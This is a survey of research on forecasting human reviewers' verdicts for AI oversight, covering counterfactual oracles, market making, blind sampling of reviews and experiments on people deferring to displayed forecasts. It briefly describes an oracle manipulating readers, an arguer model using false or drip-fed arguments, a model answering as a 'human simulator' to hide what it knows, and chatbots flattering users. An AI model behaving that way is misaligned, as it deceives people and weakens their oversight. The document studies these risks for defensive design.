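An "oracle", in AI safety, is a system that can only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worry that a capable oracle might use its answers to manipulate people. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. When people do read the answer, the oracle receives zero reward whatever happens:

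reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

Here I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by giving the outcome it expects if nobody reads the answer, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that Christiano's counterfactual oversight is the same method applied to human judgements. When the oracle predicts a reviewer's verdict, it is scored only on the cases in the hidden-forecast control described earlier.

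A forecast of what reviewers would decide without seeing it may look inaccurate once they read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the public saw a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but it would have been a poor guide to what the company would earn without a published forecast. An organisation that wants to know its reviewers' independent verdicts should prefer the kind of forecast that gave 6, and shouldn't retrain the model just because forecasts turn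 out wrong when reviewers see them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the second answer might influence the outcome. Similarly, hiding a forecast from a reviewer achieves little if the reviewer can ask another AI assistant to predict the verdict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats the method's safety as depending on, among other things, how oracles interact and whether the model internally ignores the effects of its answers being read.

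### Predicting a judge who has heard the arguments

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* uses two models. A forecaster predicts what a human judge will eventually believe about a question, and an arguer tries to change that prediction. If the forecaster starts with a 70% chance that the judge will answer "yes", the arguer might produce evidence that lowers this to 40%, then a rebuttal that raises it to 65%. This continues until no argument moves the forecast much. The judge reads the arguments and gives a final belief, which determines the forecaster's score. The developer then discards the arguer and keeps the forecaster, which should be able to predict the outcome of a discussion without anyone holding it.

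Hubinger compares the forecast to the price in a prediction market whose traders can influence the event they are betting on. Once that price settles, it already accounts for anything the traders could do. Here, the arguing model acts as the trader and influences the judge with arguments. The forecast is meant to include that influence, so its usefulness depends on whether the arguments improve the judge's beliefs. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones, and suggests letting the arguer question earlier versions of itself to expose lies. Both the forecaster and the arguer must also optimize only for the current step, because otherwise the arguer could get more reward by releasing its information in tiny pieces.

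A comment on the post gives an example in which the method is slow. A judge must add up a long list of numbers, but each argument can refer to only two of them. The number of arguments market making needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, while in debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge, it grows with the logarithm of the length. For 1,024 numbers, that is roughly a thousand steps compared with ten. Hubinger replied that the arguer could quote the forecaster's totals for each half of the list, so the judge would only have to add two numbers. This is much faster, but the judge now sees forecasts and must rely on them without being able to check them.

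There is very little evidence on how well market making works. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes showed that existing language models could play the two roles but had not implemented the training. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models trade towards a shared probability that a claim is true, rather than a prediction of a human judge's belief. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank even better-known methods, such as debate, for deployed agents.

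### Forecasting a trusted evaluator

Ozzie Gooen's "prediction-augmented evaluation" begins with human forecasters, though software could join or replace them. For example, a trusted evaluator might score research papers slowly and well. Forecasters predict the score of every paper, and the evaluator then scores a random 10%. The forecasters don't know which papers will be drawn, so they have a reason to predict every score carefully.

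*Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports a trial of this idea in which, unusually, the evaluator eventually saw forecasts of her own verdicts. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. Forecasters predicted how likely she would think each claim was to be true after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers drew eight claims at random, and she spent six hours on them. She could read the forecasters' sources and factual comments, but not their predictions and opinions, which the organisers had removed. After reaching her verdicts, she saw the removed material too and could change her mind, but she changed none of the verdicts.

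The reviewer changed none of her eight decisions, a weight of 0 on the forecast, but she was only one person and had already committed herself. Even if the eight decisions were independent of each other, this result would be consistent with a true rate of change of up to about 31%. Her first verdicts were also not fully independent of the forecasters, who had supplied some of her evidence. The organisers list a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy" among the trial's weaknesses.

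The combined forecast of 19 people recruited through forecasting circles was fairly good. On average, it scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own quick guesses before the research, and the forecasts of a group of online workers, scored about as badly as giving a 5% chance to something that then happens. But the organisers estimated that the good forecasts cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly.

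In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen later argued that the evaluator should start from all the information the forecasters have and mainly check whether their forecasts are well calibrated. If they are, further research will not, on average, move the answer away from the forecast. This would save the evaluator time, but the argument assumes good calibration, and an evaluator who starts from the forecasters' information may share their mistakes. Blind evaluations are a stronger test of calibration.

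### Checking 50 items out of 1,000

For example, an organisation might use a model to forecast "approve" or "reject" for each of 1,000 proposed code changes. It stores the forecasts and sends a random 50 of the changes to reviewers with the forecasts hidden. The reviewers approve 42 and reject 8. The model correctly predicted 41 of the approvals and 4 of the rejections, which is 45 of the 50 verdicts, or 90%.

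With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The model probably predicts the wrong verdict for between 40 and 200 of the 950 changes that nobody reviewed. Halving the margin of error would take about four times as many reviews.

Forecasting "approve" for every change would have matched 84% of the verdicts. The model missed half of the rejections, which matters more for oversight. With only eight rejections in the sample, the share it catches could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 78%. The sample could also miss a rare problem. If 20 of the 1,000 changes would expose customers' card numbers, there is a 35% chance that none of them is among the 50 sampled.

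If the same 50 reviewers had seen the forecasts and given them a weight of 0.4, they would have changed their verdicts to match the forecast in two of the five disagreements. Agreement would have been 94%, as in the earlier example of a hidden-forecast control. The new interval, from 84% to 98%, accounts for sampling error but not for the forecast's influence. Reviewing all 1,000 changes with the forecasts displayed would make the estimate more precise without correcting for that influence.

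The organisation couldn't correct the number afterwards, because it wouldn't know the weight. Agreement of 94% could also come from a model that matched 94% of independent verdicts and had no influence, or from one that matched only 70% and had a weight of 0.8.

It would also lose two of the five corrections that the sample was meant to collect. If the model had wrongly predicted approval in both cases, the reviewers would have approved two changes they would otherwise have rejected.

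Random selection matters as well as hiding the forecasts. If the organisation sent reviewers the 50 changes the model was least certain about, it would probably find more mistakes, but it couldn't apply the error rate to the other 950. It could draw one sample to find mistakes and a separate random sample to estimate the error rate.

### The reviewer's blind spots

The main objection to all these designs is that a model of human approval misses whatever people miss. A blind sample doesn't help, because it checks the forecast against the reviewer's verdict, not against whether the change is sound. If 30 of the 1,000 changes contain a flaw that no reviewer can spot, a perfect forecaster predicts approval for all 30, and any that enter the sample count as correct forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit in MONA, which can't stop a chatbot from telling users what they already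 believe if overseers rate those answers highly.

The problem is worse when the AI system knows something the reviewer doesn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on getting models to reveal what they know, compares a "human simulator", which answers as a person would after looking at the available evidence, with a "direct translator", which reports what the model itself has worked out. The two give the same answer wherever the person is right, so rewarding agreement with correct human answers doesn't favor either one. One proposal was to reward answers that are harder to predict. The report counters that a human simulator could use the model's hidden knowledge just as a source of random numbers. Its answers would vary more but still reflect only what the person could have known.

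Supporters of these designs can reply that the model could predict a considered verdict rather than a hurried one. Christiano's overseer can hypothetically have hours to think, many assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. For example, the model could predict whether the programmer would approve the payment change after four hours with a security specialist, rather than whether they will approve it in the next minute.

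Someone then has to do some of those longer reviews so that the developer can score the forecasts against them. At five minutes each, quick reviews of all 1,000 changes would take about 83 hours. Four-hour reviews of just 50 would take 200 hours, not counting the specialist's time. In 83 hours, the organisation could complete about 21 long reviews, and an accuracy of 90% measured on them would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way.

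In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposes a direct test of these forecasts, using cases that people review at length. For each case, researchers could record the overseer's quick verdict, the model's forecast and the overseer's verdict after long deliberation. If the forecast matched the later verdict more often than the quick verdict did, that would be a good argument for acting on the forecast when nobody has time for a long review. Christiano prefers to predict the verdict an overseer would reach after a few hours of ordinary thought, because much longer reflection might change what the overseer cares about.

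These proposals also work only if more time and help improve reviewers' verdicts, which isn't always the case. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Participants did not see forecasts of their own verdicts. After the research, they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A model that accurately predicted the verdicts people reached after research would have reproduced this added confidence in wrong answers. To find out whether longer review removes a blind spot, an organisation needs some cases whose correct answer it already knows, such as code changes with planted flaws.

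## Laboratory experiments: people shown forecasts of their own choices and ratings

Few researchers have shown people a forecast of their own decision and then let them decide. Their experiments mostly involved small gifts of money, choices between pictures, and ratings of films, television shows, jokes and songs. None of the participants were checking anyone else's work, but these experiments are still the closest evidence available because the forecasts were about the participants' own behavior.

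### A forecast of how much people will give

Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, recruited 754 people online in the US and UK to play the dictator game. Each had 200 points, worth £2, and decided how many to send to an anonymous stranger, who had no say.

Participants first answered questions about themselves, including their age, education, income, religion and number of siblings. A classifier trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games used these answers to predict whether each person would send 0 to 50 points, 51 to 100, or 101 to 200. People in one group then saw their forecasts, in the form "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points." People in a control group read that they would not receive a personalised prediction. In the remaining group, an earlier participant whom the researchers called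 a "human expert" had decided whether each person would see their forecast.

The software made a forecast for everyone, including those who never saw one, so this experiment has the hidden-forecast control described earlier.

The forecasts were not very accurate. The classifier correctly predicted 61.7% of the decisions held back for testing. The researchers told participants that it was 85.1% more accurate than a random guess, which is correct if a random guess is right a third of the time. But about 70% of the decisions in their data fell in the middle range, so always predicting the middle range would have been right more often than the classifier.

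To look for defiance, Gorny and colleagues measured how far each gift fell outside its predicted range, as a percentage of the £2. A gift inside the range counted as zero, and a gift below it counted as negative. The average was −2.9 points in the control group and −4.3 in the group that saw forecasts. The 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20), and a rank-based test showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.98).

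The group that saw forecasts gave less than the control group, averaging 31.5% of the money compared with 35.8%. The difference is about 9p out of £2 (p = 0.02).

It is hard to say whether this was a move towards the forecast or away from it. Someone who would have sent 90 points but sends 60 has cut the gift by a third, yet a forecast of 51 to 100 is correct for both amounts. The ranges are too wide to calculate how much weight people gave the forecast.

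Among the 460 people whose gifts landed in the predicted range, the control group gave 46.8%, close to an even split, and the group that saw forecasts gave 41.4%. Perhaps seeing "between 51 and 100" made a gift of 60 seem as normal as a gift of 100, so that people who would have split the money evenly felt able to keep a bit more. Gorny and colleagues tested for something like this and found no significant difference between the groups in participants' beliefs about what others gave or how appropriate each range was. However, the appropriateness questions covered whole ranges, and this shift happened within one. The comparison also selects people by what they gave, which seeing the forecast may have influenced, so the two groups may not contain the same sort of people.

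The best evidence of defiance comes from people who generally dislike being told what to do. After the game, participants filled in a questionnaire measuring this trait, called reactance. Among the 346 who scored above the median, those who saw the forecast gave amounts further below their predicted range than the control group did, by 3.6 points when the forecast came directly from the AI and 4.5 when an expert had approved it. Gorny and colleagues found no significant effect among the other participants.

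This evidence is weaker than it looks. The analysis was exploratory, and participants answered the questionnaire after choosing. Finding an effect in one half of the sample but not the other also doesn't establish that the halves differ, which would require testing the difference directly. Participants also shifted towards keeping more money. They could have proved the software wrong by sending 150 points, but that would have been expensive. The forecast may have given people an excuse to be a little selfish as much as it provoked them to defy it.

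### Why someone might defy a correct forecast

Gorny and colleagues explain defiance with a model in which people value the belief that they are free. A giver chooses a share x of the money to send, and the satisfaction is

u(x) − αx + v(p)

Here u(x) is the pleasure of giving, αx is the cost, and p is how strongly the giver believes afterwards that their choices are free rather than predictable. The function v rises with p because people like to think of themselves as free. Givers learn about themselves from their own choices, so p is higher when they miss the forecast than when they match it.

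For example, suppose a giver is initially 60% sure of being free. A free person would match the forecast half the time, and a predictable person would match it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the belief after matching the forecast is

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 45%

If the giver does something else, the probability that a predictable person would act this way is 0.1 instead of 0.9, and the belief rises to 88%, which is 43 percentage points higher than if the giver had followed the forecast. If every 10 points of this belief were worth 2p to the giver, defying the forecast would be worth about 9p, and the giver would change the gift whenever doing so cost less than that.

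In this model, givers are tempted to change their choice only when the forecast is right, because they can disprove a wrong forecast by doing what they already planned. A researcher who calculated only weights would miss all of this defiance, because weights are undefined when the forecast is right. The defiance would still appear as lower agreement with the forecast than in a control group whose forecasts were hidden. A reviewer who behaved this way would abandon verdicts they actually held, including good ones.

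A more accurate forecaster poses a bigger threat. If a predictable person would match the forecast 99% of the time instead of 90%, the difference between matching and defying it grows from 43 points to 56. Gorny and colleagues therefore suspect that their results understate the effect, because many participants saw a wrong forecast and the ranges were broad.

They also suggest that people who start with a stronger belief in their freedom will respond more, but the model doesn't generally imply this. A giver who is initially 90% sure of being free ends up at 83% after matching the forecast and 98% after defying it, a difference of only about 14 points, because one choice can't change such a strong belief much. The model also doesn't predict which way people will deviate. Giving more and giving less are equally good evidence of freedom, so something else, such as wanting the money, is needed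 to explain why the gifts fell.

According to Gorny and colleagues, Hannah and colleagues (1975) gave participants a personality test and had them make a series of choices between two card designs. The experimenters then told participants that the test predicted their next choices, and described its accuracy as low, medium or high. Participants who were told the accuracy was medium or high chose against the predictions more often than those who were told it was low.

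The predictions and accuracy figures were fictitious, and participants earned the same whatever they chose. They lost almost nothing by switching from one card design to another, so even a slight wish to feel free could determine their choice. Participants also made more contrary choices when the claimed accuracy was higher, but comparing accuracy levels doesn't show how much a forecast changed their choices compared with no forecast.

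### Forecasts that people know about but can't see

In the dictator game, people gave the least when the human expert had decided against showing them a forecast. They read that the expert "did not find the tool helpful" and that they would therefore not see their prediction. They gave about 29% of the money, compared with about 32% among people who saw a forecast with the expert's approval and 36% in the control group, which knew about the tool but saw no forecast.

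The gap of almost 7 points between the withheld group and the control group is statistically significant, but the gap between the withheld group and those who saw an approved forecast is not (p = 0.38). The experiment therefore doesn't show that withholding a forecast affects gifts more than showing one does. Gorny and colleagues interpret the low gifts as reciprocity, with participants punishing unkind treatment. But the gifts went to a stranger who had nothing to do with the decision, and only about a third of that group had their forecast withheld.

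Still, two groups that saw no forecast behaved differently from each other, apparently because they read different reasons for not seeing one. An organisation that hides forecasts on some cases is therefore probably safer telling reviewers that it shows them at random than suggesting that somebody judged the forecast unhelpful.

Merely knowing that a forecast exists can influence a choice. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants can take only Box B or both Box A and Box B. Box A contains $1. They learn that an AI system has already predicted their choice, and that Box B contains $3 if it predicted they would take only Box B and nothing if it predicted they would take both.

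Participants did not see the forecast before choosing, so they could not follow or defy it as a reviewer with a forecast on the screen can. The experiment therefore measures the effect of believing in a forecaster rather than reading a forecast.

Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B. In the first two studies, about 43% of people still took only Box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with about 18% when a random device had filled the box. Believing in an AI predictor therefore multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Taking only Box B cost the group that believed in the predictor 10.7% of its possible earnings if the box was full and 42.9% if it was empty.

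Giving up the dollar can make sense to someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability q, Box B alone pays an average of 3q dollars and both boxes pay an average of 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars, so taking only Box B is better when q is above two-thirds.

On average, participants' stated beliefs don't reach that threshold. In the second study, they thought the AI's predictions were right about 62% of the time. At 62%, taking both boxes is worth $2.14 and taking only Box B is worth $1.86, even for someone who reasons in this way. Those who took one box also did not report significantly more confidence in the AI's accuracy than those who took both. Naito and Shirado propose that the people who gave up the dollar also tended more strongly to act as they expected to. That is possible, but they infer it from the choices. Participants' beliefs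 about free will made no difference to their choices, which is some evidence against any theory that explains the choices mainly by belief in free will.

The effect also occurs when the prediction comes from a human expert. In another of the studies, 303 people read short stories with the same structure, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and an application for freelance work. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's.

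In the final study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the forecast after each one. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted they would take only Box B, and for the other half it always predicted both boxes. Its accuracy across both groups rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, although the forecasts never changed.

The whole rise came from the people forecast to take both boxes. Their Box B was always empty, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing, and they increasingly switched to taking both. By the last round, only 30.6% still took one box, so the forecast was right for the other 69.4%. In the other group, the share taking one box stayed about the same.

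The forecast fulfilled itself because it set the payments and people learned from them. A forecast of a reviewer's verdict wouldn't normally set any payments, but it might have a similar effect if an employer questioned every reviewer who disagreed with the software, because reviewers would learn that disagreeing leads to extra work and trouble. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout, but a manager looking only at the measured accuracy would have seen the system appear to improve.

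### Predicted ratings of films, shows and jokes

Websites that recommend films or music often display a predicted rating, such as "we think you'd give this 4 stars". This is a forecast of the user's verdict, because it predicts how the user will rate the item, though the industry calls it a recommendation.

In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film recommender to re-rate films. For some films, the screen showed no prediction, and users mostly repeated their earlier rating. For others, it showed a "prediction" that was really the user's earlier rating, either unchanged or raised or lowered by one point. Users tended to rate towards the number displayed, whether or not it was accurate.

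The design works well because the earlier rating records the user's independent verdict. Since the forecast was distorted by exactly one point, the average shift in the rating equals the weight users gave the forecast. Users could tell when a system manipulated its predictions, but their ratings still shifted. A user who notices that a system is generally unreliable still doesn't know which of its predictions are wrong.

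These users were remembering films they had seen perhaps years before, and may have relied on the displayed number because their memories had faded. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ruled this out in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* by having people rate things they had just seen.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before watching, some read that the recommender system predicted they would rate the show 1.5, and others read that it predicted 4.5. The researchers had invented both numbers. Another two groups saw the forecast after watching but before rating. Two more were also told that the system was "in its early stages of development" and that its forecast was tentative.

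A second experiment, with 197 people, used a real recommender to predict each person's rating of a show they had not seen. The researchers displayed that prediction either unchanged or raised or lowered by 1.5 stars. In a third experiment, 61 people each rated 40 jokes while seeing predicted ratings. Some predictions were accurate, and others were too high or too low by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars.

In every case the highest and lowest forecasts were 3 stars apart. Dividing the difference between the resulting ratings by 3 gives the weight, by the same method as for the wheel of fortune earlier.

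| What people saw | Average rating, high forecast | Average rating, low forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented forecast, before the show | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.23 |
| Invented forecast, after the show | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.18 |
| Invented forecast from an "early stages" system | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.08 |
| Real prediction for a show, moved by 1.5 | 0.40 above the real prediction | 0.12 below it | 0.17 |
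| Real prediction for a joke, moved by 1.5 | 0.53 above the real prediction | 0.53 below it | 0.35 |

Most of the weights are lower than the 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice from a neutrally described adviser. They are still large, given that the number was often made up and that participants had just watched the show for at least 20 minutes and could have relied on their own reaction.

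The forecast's effect did not differ significantly between people who saw it before the show and those who saw it after. If the forecast worked by changing how much people enjoyed the show, for example by making viewers who expected a bad comedy laugh less, it should have had less influence when shown afterwards. It seems instead to have influenced how people translated their experience into a rating.

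The forecast's effect on ratings was also roughly proportional to the distortion. Across the jokes, each extra star in the displayed forecast raised the rating by about 0.35 stars, with no sign that people discounted larger distortions. This supports the constant weight assumed in the theory section's simple equation, at least for errors of up to 1.5 stars, but these experiments did not test absurdly wrong forecasts.

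People varied a lot around the average of 0.35. The correlation between the distortion and the change in ratings, calculated separately for each person, averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. So some people followed the forecasts closely and others hardly at all. With 40 jokes each, a few negative values would turn up by chance, so they are not good evidence that anyone defied the forecasts.

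The influence also hid part of the forecasts' error, as the equation predicts. When the researchers displayed a joke forecast 1.5 stars above the real prediction, the ratings were 0.53 stars above the real prediction, so the displayed forecast missed by only 0.97 stars. Jokes without a displayed forecast got ratings very close to the real predictions, so without any influence the false forecast would have missed by about 1.5 stars.

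The results for accurate forecasts are just as important for oversight. In the experiment with real predictions for television shows, people who saw the accurate forecast rated the show an average of 0.13 stars above it. People who saw no forecast rated their show an average of 0.14 stars above the system's hidden prediction. Showing an accurate forecast therefore had no detectable effect on the average gap between rating and prediction, which also fits the equation.

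### Predicted ratings and prices

The same researchers later asked whether predicted ratings influence what people will pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), participants rated at least 50 songs, then saw star ratings beside songs they did not own and named the price they would pay for each. The stars in the first study were random, but participants believed the software had calculated them from their past preferences, as the researchers explain in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*.

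Regressions in the appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations* imply that each extra random star raised the price people offered by about 18%. The figure was about 13% in the second study, which distorted real predictions, and about 10% in the third, where every participant had to listen to a sample of the song before naming a price.

The fall from 18% to 10% fits the idea that people rely less on a forecast once they have better evidence. However, the studies also differed in other ways, including how many songs appeared on a page, so the comparison is only suggestive. Listening to the song clearly did not remove the effect. In the third study, the effect also did not measurably fade as people worked through the list, even though each song gave them another chance to compare the stars with what they heard.

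The recommender was only slightly more accurate than predicting that each user would give every song their own average rating. Its typical error was 0.78 stars on the 5-star scale, compared with 0.85 for the simpler method. People let the forecasts influence their spending without any indication of how little information the forecasts contained about them.

A star rating and a price are on different scales, so participants weren't simply copying a number. The finding is therefore relevant to a reviewer who sees "92% likely to approve" and then judges something else about the same case, such as how urgently a problem needs fixing.

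### Why ratings moved more than choices

In nearly every comparison, people shown a distorted rating moved their own ratings towards it. In the dictator game and the card experiment, people showed no clear movement towards the forecast and some movement away from it. Part of this difference comes from the methods. The rating experiments displayed false numbers far from what people would have said, which makes a pull easiest to see. Gorny and colleagues displayed real forecasts, which usually included what the person would have done anyway. When Adomavicius and colleagues displayed real forecasts, participants' ratings hardly moved either. A fair comparison would require telling people who were about to split £2 evenly that they would send between 0 and 50 points, which none of these experiments did.

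Even so, there are good reasons to expect a real difference. People are often unsure exactly how much they like something. A viewer may know that a comedy was fairly good without knowing whether that means 3 stars or 3.5, so a displayed 4 is easy to accept. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that the bias arises partly because the forecast and the answer use the same scale, and that showing the forecast graphically instead of as a number reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The dictator game also has a scale, but the even split is an obvious reference point, and each point on the scale is an amount of money.

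Stakes alone don't explain the contrast. The prices people put on songs moved towards the forecast even though money was involved, while choices between card designs moved away even though nothing depended on them. Whose money or pride is affected by following the forecast, and in which direction, seems to matter more. Following a high forecast in the dictator game means giving more away, while following one for a song means paying more for something the software predicts you will enjoy.

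The wording may matter as well. "Our recommender system thinks that you would rate the show" presents the forecast as an opinion the viewer can accept or reject, while "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points" states the decision as fact before the person has made it. None of these experiments varied the wording alone, so its effect is a guess. In a related result, Gorny and colleagues found that people agreed slightly more that the forecast had felt like advice when an expert had approved it than when the same sentence came straight from the AI (2.76 versus 2.40 on average).

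People may also care more about their freedom when deciding how generous to be with a stranger, which is a decision about what kind of person they are, than when rating a situation comedy. But defiance can occur in ordinary consumer choices too. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, found that people sometimes deliberately went against unsolicited expert advice when it contradicted their first impression of the options. Those recommendations contradicted what the person wanted, whereas in the model by Gorny and colleagues, the threat comes from a forecast that agrees with what the person wants. The two accounts therefore predict defiance in opposite cases, and a study that recorded people's first impressions before showing them a forecast could distinguish between them.

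Claims about accuracy seem to have opposite effects in the two kinds of task. Describing the television recommender as an early version cut the weight people gave its forecasts from 0.23 to 0.08, which suggests that they followed it more when it seemed credible. In the card experiment, credibility made people go against the forecasts. Both responses are reasonable on their own terms, since a good forecaster gives people better information about what they will like and also shows them more convincingly that they are predictable.

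Code review resembles both experiments. A programmer who must score a change out of 10 is in much the same position as the television viewers, with a vague impression to turn into a number, and will probably drift towards a displayed score. Clicking "approve" beneath the words "you are 92% likely to approve" is more like the dictator game, except that the programmer has a professional reason to get the answer right and can check it against the code. A programmer would gain little by rejecting a working change just to feel free. The bigger risk may be that the forecast sways a programmer with no strong view, as it swayed viewers hesitating between 3 stars and 3.5.

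## Annotation experiments: people labelling data with a model's answer in view

Annotators label data for AI developers. They might mark a comment as abusive, choose the better of two chatbot replies or check a figure from a company report. Developers use some of these labels to train models, including reward models, and others to test them. Human labels matter for testing because models don't reliably label text as people would. Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found that GPT-4's labels were generally good but differed significantly from human judgement on many tasks, so they consider it essential to check automated labels against human ones.

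To save time, developers often show annotators a model's answer and ask them to correct it. This pre-label is in effect a guess at the label the annotator will give. If the model was trained on earlier annotators' labels, the pre-label is an actual forecast of the annotator's verdict. In most of the experiments below, though, the answer came from a general-purpose model or from the researchers, and it was presented as a suggestion or as a statement about the item. These experiments are therefore mainly evidence about recommendations and predictions about the case.

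### How far the labels move

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 350 online workers make 7,000 annotations in four experimental conditions. (Schroeder and colleagues give the number of workers as 410 in the version they posted online.) The main task used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Workers ticked any of 20 themes that applied to a quote, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it.

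One group worked unaided. A second saw a list of "Suggested tags" from GPT-4, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth found the suggested themes already highlighted on the form.

Majorities of unaided workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had suggested for the same quotes. Majorities of workers who could see the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. The unaided group serves as a hidden-forecast control, so the earlier formula applies. It gives a weight of (0.81 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.68 for the 81% figure and 0.78 for the 87% figure.

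Those weights describe majorities of five, which exaggerate how much individual workers defer. If every worker ticked each suggested theme with the same probability, raising that probability from 45% to 70% would raise the chance of a majority ticking it from 41% to 84%. The weight for one worker would then be about 0.45, close to the 0.48 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice from a favourably described adviser. This is a rough estimate, because GPT-4's suggestions weren't all equally plausible, but it shows how ordinary deference by each person can produce much stronger deference by a panel.

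Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful in all three formats, but highlighting made unanimous acceptance particularly common. When the form highlighted the suggested themes, 38% of them were chosen by all five workers, compared with 8% when workers were unaided.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately influenced people's choices. A preference model is a formula for predicting which of two options a person will prefer. A learning algorithm uses the formula to infer what people value from their choices, and it gets those values wrong if people choose in some other way. The researchers tried to get people to choose as the formula predicts, instead of changing the formula.

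Participants learned a delivery game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. A formula called "partial return" predicts that people prefer the route that has earned more points so far. Another, called "regret", predicts that they prefer the route that has given up fewer points compared with the best possible play. The formulas might disagree about a van that collects coins while driving away from its destination, with partial return favouring its route and regret favouring the other.

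The table gives the share of choices that matched each formula. The weights in the last column come from the same calculation as before, with the formula's prediction in place of the forecast.

| What the researchers did | Formula | Match without it | Match with it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's points | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | 0.52 |
| Displayed each route's regret | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | 0.45 |
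| Trained people to use the formula | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | 0.47 |
| Trained people to use the formula | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | 0.21 |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | 0.66 |
| Trained people, then switched to a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.01 |

Displaying the points or regret comes closest to showing a forecast of the verdict, because participants saw the quantities the formula uses to make its prediction, though not the prediction itself. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but about half of the choices that would have differed from the formula's prediction matched it instead.

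The training results are harder to interpret because each group had only ten people and the researchers also changed the question. People trained in partial return had to say "which path has the highest score so far", which is a calculation rather than a preference. When they were asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, their average answer was 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the equivalent question about regret. People can evidently apply a rule to most cases while having doubts about it.

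Training in regret had no effect once people moved to the new game. Regret is harder to calculate, and these participants found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return. Untrained people already matched the regret formula 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

Rewording the question had the smallest effect. With nine people in each group, changing "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no detectable shift towards regret. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to a random place, a question meant to encourage a third formula shifted people towards regret instead.

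### What influenced labels do to a model's score

Schroeder and colleagues also used their workers' labels to grade the models. They calculated an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the labels people applied and adds few others. Each model, unchanged, scored higher against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions than against unaided labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and the score for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For the theme "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

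The theory of displayed forecasts predicts this kind of inflation. GPT-4's measured error, its shortfall from a perfect score, fell by about 60%, from 0.53 to 0.21.

The assisted labels may have been better than the unaided ones. The workers were new to a difficult task, and Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have taught them how to do it. The higher score cannot show that the labels improved, because copying would also have raised it, and there was no independent correct answer to check them against. One way to investigate would be to score GPT-4 on labels made with Llama's help. If the suggestions had taught people to label correctly, GPT-4 should gain almost as much from those labels as from labels made with its own help. This test would be imperfect, because the two models agree with each other more than with unaided workers (an F1 score of 0.62) and may share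 mistakes.

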